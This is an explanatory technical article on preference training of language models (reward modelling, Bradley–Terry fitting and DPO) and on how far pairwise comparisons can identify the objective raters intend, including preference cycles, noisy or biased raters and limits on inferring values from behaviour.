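# Whether preference-trained models recover the objective their raters intend

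## How language models are trained on pairwise comparisons

Preference training shapes a language model's behaviour with large numbers of judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Before this stage, developers train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then usually fine-tune it on example answers so that it replies to a request instead of continuing it. This earlier training rewards resemblance to text that people wrote, whether good or bad. Developers have no formula for a good summary or a tactful reply to use instead, but people can often tell which of two attempts is better, even when they could not easily write either.

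The people who make the comparisons are called *raters*, or in many papers labelers or annotators. Each rater chooses by some standard, such as accuracy or usefulness to the person who asked, and that standard is the *intended objective*. Training uses only a record of the choices, so the central question about the method is whether the model comes to follow the standard behind them.

### From instructions to a recorded choice

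In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and published an excerpt of their raters' instructions. One of the posts is by a 20-year-old man who has his first date the next day. They will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants to know what to bring and what to do there. One model's summary mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and repeats his two questions. Another model's opens by saying this is his first ever date, then mentions the cycling and his nerves, and asks for tips.

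The instructions listed six qualities: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, concision and matching its style. Qualities near the top of the list generally counted for more, but the instructions set no exact weights, so raters had to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. A rater who puts essence first would probably choose the second summary, since the post's main point depends on this being a first date, but one who cares more about brevity might choose the first, which is slightly shorter.

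Before choosing, the raters read summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought the summaries meant. They then marked a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The training loss used only which summary the rater favored, not the rater's confidence, reasons or identity. This reduces each judgment to a *pairwise comparison*, which consists of a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected.

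Projects collect these comparisons in different ways. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses at once. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. To save money, they had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long reports side by side and could not choose a tie. They also had to write down the main reason for each choice, but the project kept those reasons for auditing and did not train on them.

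The meaning of a rater's choice depends on the instructions. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this priority for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A rater could therefore have followed both sets of instructions correctly and made opposite choices between the same two responses.

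### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison names a winner, but training needs a score. The usual bridge between them is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number, its reward, and assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. (The odds are the probability of preferring the first response divided by the probability of preferring the second.) For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, this means

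$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If the first has a reward one unit higher, it wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If its reward is three units higher, it wins about 95% of the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one will beat the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes however large the difference in reward.

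To fit the rewards, developers look for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training lowers its average over the data set. Suppose the current rewards put one summary of the beach post a unit above the other. If the rater chose that summary, the loss is 0.31; if the rater chose the other, it is 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a fitted reward as a proxy. Developers should test it on comparisons held back from training and by the behaviour it leads to, and should not read it as an absolute measure of quality.

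### Reward modelling

*Reward modelling* uses these pieces in two stages. It is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that some writers also use that name for the direct method described below.

The first stage produces the reward model. Developers take a language model, typically one they already fine-tuned on example answers, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on the comparisons with the loss above. The trained model can score any response to any prompt, including responses no rater has seen. Its score is the *explicit reward*.

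The second stage trains the language model itself. For this purpose the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Raters take no part in this. Ouyang and colleagues ran the stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, with the reward model standing in for the people whose choices it had learned to predict. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

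$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would seldom give. The weight β sets how strongly the reward is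 reduced for moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs, so a summary ten times as probable as under the reference policy had its reward reduced by 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 units.

They gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of high-scoring response, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because the reward model's scores are based on comparisons between particular responses and may be inaccurate for very different ones.

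### Direct preference optimization

The two-stage procedure needs several large models at once and is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Starting from the KL-penalised objective and the Bradley–Terry model, they derived a loss that applies to the policy directly. Their method, *direct preference optimization* or DPO, works through a fixed file of comparisons. For each one it computes how much more or less probable the preferred response has become since the start of training, does the same for the rejected response, and adjusts the policy to widen the difference. The loss on one comparison is

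$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward replaced by β times a log-ratio of probabilities, which is called the *implicit reward* of a response. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model. The loss contains no separate KL term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference policy in the formula introduces the constraint.

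With β at 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%, requires the probability of the preferred response to rise by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of the rejected one. Small changes at each word can produce this increase, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its words. A relative gain of 11% at each of a hundred words is enough.

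Each update also has a weight, which is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight. Ideally, the responses in the file come from the reference policy. Developers who use a public data set but don't have the model that generated its responses can first train a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses.

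### History and current use

Christiano and colleagues (2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only on human examples. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general requests from OpenAI's customers, using a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and raters preferred even its smallest version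 to the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. DPO followed in 2023 and soon had many variants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes one that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response and another that doesn't use a reference policy.

Preference training is now one of three kinds of training that follow the initial training on text, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions up to November 2026). Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in the expected format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes both reward modelling and DPO, covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Human comparisons enter mainly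 through preference fine-tuning, but they are not the only source of preference labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources. An AI system that labels responses usually follows written criteria, so human intentions still influence the labels, but through a rubric instead of a person's choice between two responses.

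Research projects from 2026 use human comparisons at different stages. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses them in training. Two to six raters per prompt compare responses that handle sensitive information, and their choices and written reasons are used to compute the reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trains on a different kind of reward and uses human comparisons only afterwards, when three human annotators and four AI judges compare 150 pairs of responses. Several of the benchmarks listed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also use human choices to test reward models, taking one person's judgment or a majority of human votes as the correct answer.

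Little public information exists about how the leading commercial models are trained. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, and data that vendors and experienced professionals created for training. Any of these could include comparisons, but the summary does not count comparisons separately, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the model's behaviour comes from human choices between responses.

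### Where the objective can be lost

A rater's standard influences a model's behaviour through three steps, and the objective can be distorted at each. In the first, the rater chooses between responses, and the choice may not reflect what the rater intends. Raters misread, get tired and lack expertise, and they often have to guess what is wanted. Ouyang and colleagues' raters, for example, judged responses to strangers' prompts and had to infer what those strangers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier summarisation project ended with summaries that the raters considered good, although the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

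Training can learn the wrong reward even when every rater's choice is sound, because several standards may fit the same comparisons. The learned reward, whether explicit or implicit, may not match the standard the raters applied. Training a policy to pursue high reward adds a second risk, since the policy can produce responses unlike any the raters compared, and the reward may not reflect what the raters meant in those cases. DPO learns the reward and the behaviour in a single step, but it still has both problems.

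Asking whether a model recovers the intended objective assumes that there is only one. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts also influenced the raters' choices. When these people want different things, someone still has to decide whose intention the model should follow.

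## What comparisons can reveal about an objective

Later sections deal with raters' disagreements and mistakes, but even without these problems, a developer cannot simply infer an objective from a set of comparisons. In the most favourable case, a single rater applies one standard to every prompt, and the developer can collect unlimited comparisons. The standard gives each response a definite value, its *utility*, and the rater's choices depart from it only through the random variation that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Even then, how much of the standard the developer can recover depends on what counts as recovery.

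### Three standards of recovery

*Recovering the reward* means finding the difference in utility between any two responses to a prompt. *Recovering the ranking* means only ordering the responses to each prompt correctly. *Recovering the best policy* means finding the policy that training would produce with the rater's utilities as the reward.

"Best" here refers to the KL-penalised objective. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives the form of the policy that maximises it:

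$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times a factor that grows with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The table applies this formula to a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and β is 1.

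| Rewards of A, B and C | Ranking | Probabilities under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | A, B, C | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| 7, 6, 5 | A, B, C | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 | A, B, C | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | A, B, C | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% |

Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the policy. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from the reference policy. Kallus points out that if the developer first decides how far the policy may diverge from the reference policy and then sets β to match, the doubled rewards lead to the same policy as the original ones.

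No choice of β fixes the last row. The ranking is correct, but the policy gives B almost as often as A because the fitted reward makes them nearly equal. A correct ranking is enough only when there is no penalty and the policy always gives the top response. The fitted reward also needs a common scale across prompts. If the fitted gaps are twice too large on cooking questions and correct on legal ones, a single β will push the policy too far on the first or not far enough on the second.

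### What perfect data leave open

Suppose that, over unlimited comparisons, the rater prefers A to B with probability 0.731, B to C with probability 0.731, and A to C with probability 0.881. The log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the data exactly. So do rewards of 7, 6 and 5. Because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the fit. These constants don't affect the policy, which never has to choose between prompts, but they make scores for different prompts incomparable. A developer who kept every response scoring above 3, for example to build a new training set, would be relying partly on arbitrary constants.

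The scale of the rewards is also open. Let κ stand for how sharply the rater's choices respond to differences in utility, so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)]\big).$$

Only the product of κ and the utility gap affects the choices. A rater with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and a κ of 1 chooses exactly like a noisier rater with utilities 4, 2 and 0 and a κ of 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for κ, so it fits a noisy rater's choices with smaller reward differences. If the true utilities are 2, 1 and 0 but κ is 0.5, the fitted rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and with β at 1 the resulting policy gives A 50.6% of the time instead of 66.5%. The reward is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind do not determine it uniquely.

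Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which of these ambiguities matter. They represent a source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate. A learner cannot distinguish two rewards that generate the same data, however much data it has. They represent the use of a reward, such as computing an optimal policy, as a second function. An ambiguity is harmless for that use if any two rewards that generate the same data also give the same result.

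Skalse and colleagues studied an agent that acts over many steps, with raters who compare whole sequences of actions. They proved that when the raters have Bradley–Terry noise with a known noise parameter κ, their comparisons determine the reward except in two respects. A learner can shift credit between the steps of a sequence, as long as every sequence's total changes by the same amount, and it can assign any reward to steps that the agent could never reach. Neither affects the optimal policy in that environment.

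Raters who never err provide less information than raters who sometimes do. An error-free rater who prefers A to B picks A every time, whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 10. A noisy rater errs more often when the gap is small, so the error rate indicates its size. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as data that may not determine the optimal policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can either get B for certain or take an even chance of A or C. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, it should take B, because the gamble is worth only 1 on average. If B's reward is 0.1 instead, it should gamble. An error-free rater makes the same choices between A, B and C in both cases. KL-penalised training also needs the sizes of the gaps, because it weighs reward against divergence from the reference model.

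These guarantees hold for one fixed environment. If the agent later moves to an environment where previously unreachable steps can happen, the comparisons don't constrain the rewards for those steps. The guarantees also depend on the exact form of the noise in the comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues think it unlikely that people fit such forms perfectly.

Some of this dependence is avoidable. The *link function* turns a gap in reward into a choice probability, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that it is σ. Suppose the developer assumes only that the link is increasing and the same for every pair. In the example, A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, so under any such link the two gaps are equal and B's reward lies midway between those of A and C. Kallus proved a general version of this argument. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B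 and C. With at least three responses and sufficiently varied comparisons, this requirement determines the rewards up to one common factor and a constant for each prompt. That is enough to recover the best policy for a given limit on divergence, provided the developer searches a class of policies that contains it.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a method for reinforcement learning from preferences that assumes only that a higher reward makes an option more likely to be preferred. The method improves the policy by estimating the sign of a difference in value, without estimating its size.

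A single link for all pairs is still a strong assumption, because some responses may be harder to judge than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response as having its own reward and noise level. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, but two further labels on individual responses, each tied to a fixed anchor, make them identifiable. The method recovered both in a simulation.

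The same choices can imply different objectives, depending on what the developer assumes about how people choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a rater has an implicit distribution over responses, $p^*$, and prefers A to B with probability $p^*(A)/(p^*(A)+p^*(B))$. This is the Bradley–Terry model written differently, and the fitted reward is the logarithm of $p^*$ plus a constant. The rater in the example would have a distribution of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the rater instead judges how much each response improves on what the reference policy usually produces, the same choices imply a different distribution.

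Dumoulin and colleagues show how much the assumption matters with a simulated rater, built from a language model that they trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under the rule above, this rater prefers sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time, because each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one. Under a rule that corrects for length, it prefers the shorter sentences only 5% of the time. A developer who saw only the first result could conclude that the rater's objective is short sentences, although the rater's own distribution consists almost entirely of long ones. Dumoulin and colleagues consider the uncorrected rule unrealistic for text of varying length, but the winners and losers alone don't establish which rule a person follows.

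### When one reward can represent the data

All of this assumes that some reward fits the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and begin with the comparisons themselves. For a given prompt $x$, let $S(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)$ be the share of the comparisons in which $y_1$ is the winner and $y_2$ the loser. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the preference probabilities if and only if each response has a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that, for every pair in the data,

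$$\frac{S(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)}{S(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1)} = \frac{h(x,y_1)}{h(x,y_2)}.$$

The left side is the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and the reward is the logarithm of $h$. In the example, $h$ is 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B and 1 for C. The odds of A beating C are 7.39, the product of the odds of A beating B and of B beating C (both 2.72). If the rater preferred A to C only 75% of the time, the odds of A beating C would be 3 and no values of $h$ would fit all three odds, although A, B, C would still be the obvious ranking.

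One way to guarantee a perfect Bradley–Terry fit is to independently draw the winner from one distribution and the loser from another. The fitted reward is then $\log\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$, the log of the ratio of the response's probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Developers can do this by taking all the winners from a good generator and all the losers from a bad one. If the good generator gives a certain response 6% of the time and the bad one 2%, the response's reward is log 3, or about 1.1. No one has judged that response, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the reward reflects anyone's standard for judging responses.

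Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues proved that when a Bradley–Terry reward fits, some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but the actual data may have a different structure. For example, if a Bradley–Terry rater judges two responses sampled from the same model, the winner and loser generally depend on each other, yet a Bradley–Terry reward fits by construction. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, as when someone produces the winner by editing the loser, but their theorem implies that dependence alone doesn't rule out a fit.

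When no reward satisfies the condition, the Bradley–Terry model is *misspecified*: it does not contain the function that generated the data. Training still settles on an answer. Pukdee and colleagues showed that, apart from constants, the training loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true preference probability}\,\|\,\text{fitted preference probability}\big)\Big],$$

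where the average counts each pair in proportion to how often the data compare it. Minimising this loss gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, which is called a KL projection. A pair that appears a thousand times pulls on the fitted rewards far more than a pair that appears once, so the result depends on the developer's choice of comparisons as well as on the rater's preferences. (DPO also performs a projection, but onto the preferences that its policy class can express.)

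A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues supports this. They started with a rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model, then altered the preferences so that no reward could fit them exactly, while keeping the projection the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training reached nearly the same rewards from both sets of data. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original rater and 6.6 for the altered one. More data brought the altered rater's fit closer to the projection but could not make it match the actual preferences.

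### How much data recovery takes

Pukdee and colleagues found that, with a finite data set, how well the fitted reward ranks new pairs depends on two quantities. One is a pair's *margin*, the gap between the two responses' true rewards. If the fitted gap is off by less than the margin, the order is still right, so pairs with wider margins can be ranked correctly despite larger errors.

*Connectivity* measures how far the comparisons in the data constrain rewards for the responses that matter later. Suppose the developer compares A with B, and C with D, but never compares across the two groups. Adding 10 to the rewards of C and D then changes nothing in the data, though it may reverse the order of A and C. That is zero connectivity. More generally, let $f$ and $g$ be two candidate reward functions, and write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the gaps they assign to a pair. The connectivity is

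$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f-g)},$$

with the variance taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. A small value means that two rewards can look almost identical on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. Pukdee and colleagues combined the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward puts in the right order. For any threshold $k$ above zero,

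$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D\,\cdot\,\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda}.$$

Here $D$ is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and typically shrinks as the data set grows. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty, so the developer needs more data to offset it. The bound applies when the class of reward models contains the true reward.

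They also tried the idea on four public preference data sets. For each data set, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They then tested all four reward models on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, one of the data sets.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
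| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins, but it does better than the two data sets that emphasise safety, whose comparisons are less related to UltraFeedback's general requests. UltraFeedback combines wide margins with fairly high connectivity. But there are only four data sets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite its much lower connectivity. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model, so accuracy measures agreement with that model, not with people. In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

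### A cycle of preferences

The clearest case of data that no reward can represent is a cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.847. If a reward reproduced them, the three gaps would have to cancel:

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

The log-odds add up to 2.54 instead. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the projection gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. The loss per comparison is 0.693, no better than guessing, whereas the true probabilities would give 0.611. Since the rewards are equal, the best policy produces A, B and C in the same proportions as the reference policy, despite the strong and consistent preferences within each pair.

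If the developer compares A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the tie breaks, and the fitted rewards become 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. This change in sampling alone makes the model rank A above C, although raters still prefer C to A 70% of the time.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward meets the ranking standard, agreeing with every majority preference, if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry condition is stricter because the log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, including loops in which the majorities are consistent. Majorities can form a cycle even when each rater's ranking is consistent. For example, if three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer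 C to A.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the two-thirds cycle to examine whether a larger reward model would help. A reward model first turns a response into a set of features and then scores the features. If A and C have the same features, they get the same reward, and the model predicts an even split when raters actually prefer A one third of the time. Better features remove that error, but no scoring of them can fit the cycle, because its log-odds add up to 2.08 and any scoring would make them add up to zero.

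Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into the information that the features discard and the inconsistency, such as a preference cycle, that no single reward can express. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, and they do not remove cycles. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limits on the data or the scoring layer, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring layer, a richer model could ignore its extra features and should do at least as well as a simpler one.

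### Inconsistent choices from uneven attention

A group whose members all hold the same standard can also produce data that no single reward fits. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who examine some pairs more effectively than others. For responses $i$ and $j$, the log-odds of choosing $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \kappa_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j).$$

The utility $u$ is the value a rater would assign after taking in everything relevant, so it closely matches the intended objective. The sharpness $\kappa_{ij}$ now varies between pairs and is low when the important difference is hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in fluent prose. The term $\eta_{ij}$ is the rater's default preference for one response because of its position, format or some other salient feature.

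In Xing's main example, A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no tilt. Raters can easily see the difference between B and C, but not the other two differences. With suitable numbers, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Every majority is correct, so counting majorities would give the correct ranking, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2. If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. B's large majority over C lifts it above A, even though most raters prefer A to B. If the developer compares A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the rewards become 1.09, 1.00 and 0, and A ranks first again.

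Uneven attention alone cannot produce the 70% cycle. Low attention moves a preference towards an even split but never past it, so the majority still favours the better response in each pair. For C to beat A, raters also need a default tilt specific to that pair. If κ is 0.1 for A and C, a tilt of about 1.05 towards C gives it 70% of the choices. A tilt that depends only on the individual response, such as a general liking for concise answers, produces no cycle when attention is even. It adds to each response's reward, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' bias as well as it would fit their considered judgment.

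Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are close in utility from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce nearly even splits, and the Bradley–Terry model represents both as small gaps in reward. Raters with lower attention (κ) must provide more labels to identify the better response, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough. For a utility gap of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels if κ is 1 and at least 325 if κ is 0.1.

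Without some restriction on tilts and attention, the comparisons are consistent with any objective. Xing proved that for any assignment of utilities, including the reverse of the true one, some set of tilts reproduces the data exactly. If there are no tilts, the majorities show which option in each compared pair has the higher utility, but not by how much. A bigger reward model does not help, because the competing explanations predict the same labels.

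Measurements other than choices can help. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap for every choice. Some participants' choices were six times as sensitive to that gap as others', which is direct evidence that κ varies between people. The choices contained almost no information about the size of the gap, but response times were informative. People took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps. The experiment doesn't show whether response times are as informative when people compare long pieces of text.

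Xing looked for the same kind of inconsistency in judgments about language models, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. A single score per model could not represent 4.2% of the log-odds pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred simulated data sets. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to borderline significance.

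The votes give fairly good evidence that no single score fits them perfectly, but they also suggest that one comes close. After a correction for noise, the best-fitting score lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. Uneven attention could explain the inconsistency, but differences between prompts or between voters could explain it equally well, because the votes pool many people and compare models across many prompts rather than responses to one prompt.

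## When raters' choices differ from what they intend

Xing's raters had a clear standard but sometimes failed to notice which response met it. Recorded choices can also differ from the intended objective for other reasons, and the damage to training depends on the cause.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A preference data set records slips, biases, uninformed judgments and forced choices in the same way. Suppose a rater means to reward accuracy and compares two answers about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One is short and correct, and the other is longer, sounds more certain and is wrong. A rater who recognises the correct answer but clicks the wrong button has made a slip. A rater who picks the wrong answer because its length and confidence make it seem better shows a bias towards features they would not endorse on reflection. If the wrong answer cites a food-safety guideline that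 doesn't exist and the rater can't look it up, choosing it may be a sensible judgment made without the relevant facts. If the rater instead compares two nearly identical replies to "Hello", they may have no preference, but the form still requires a choice.

Slips do the least harm. Suppose 10% of the answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the rater is the one from the previous section, whose utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The rater then chooses A over B 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, and A over C 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%. The fitted utility gaps shrink a little, but in every pair most answers still favor the option with the higher utility, and more data makes those majorities clearer.

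This holds only while the errors have no common direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain, for example from labelling distressing material, could change what raters prefer over an extended period. They argue that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out, but a persistent shift in one direction remains however many labels the developer collects. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. The same distinction applies to biases and missing facts. If most raters mistake confidence for accuracy, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the wrong objective.

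### Whether behaviour alone can separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observing people's choices can reveal such biases by itself. Their argument is about inferring goals from actions in general, which include a rater's choice between two responses.

They model a person with two components. The reward $R$ represents what the person wants, and the *planner* $p$ turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

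1. Assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then adds nothing, so any remaining uncertainty about the person's goals is permanent.
2. Any reward is compatible with this behaviour. For whatever $R$ one proposes, there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway.
3. The observer could prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. But every valid pair of planner and reward can be used to compute the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
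4. Some absurd explanations come close to that minimum. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. A third is that they want to avoid everything they do, and always take the action they like least.
5. A reasonable explanation takes more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details.

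If all five steps hold, an observer who prefers simple explanations will arrive at an absurd one. The observer also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour at almost the same complexity. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

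Armstrong and Mindermann proved the second step. They also proved the claims about simplicity, but only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, since a contrived language could use a single character to stand for the reasonable explanation. The fifth step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

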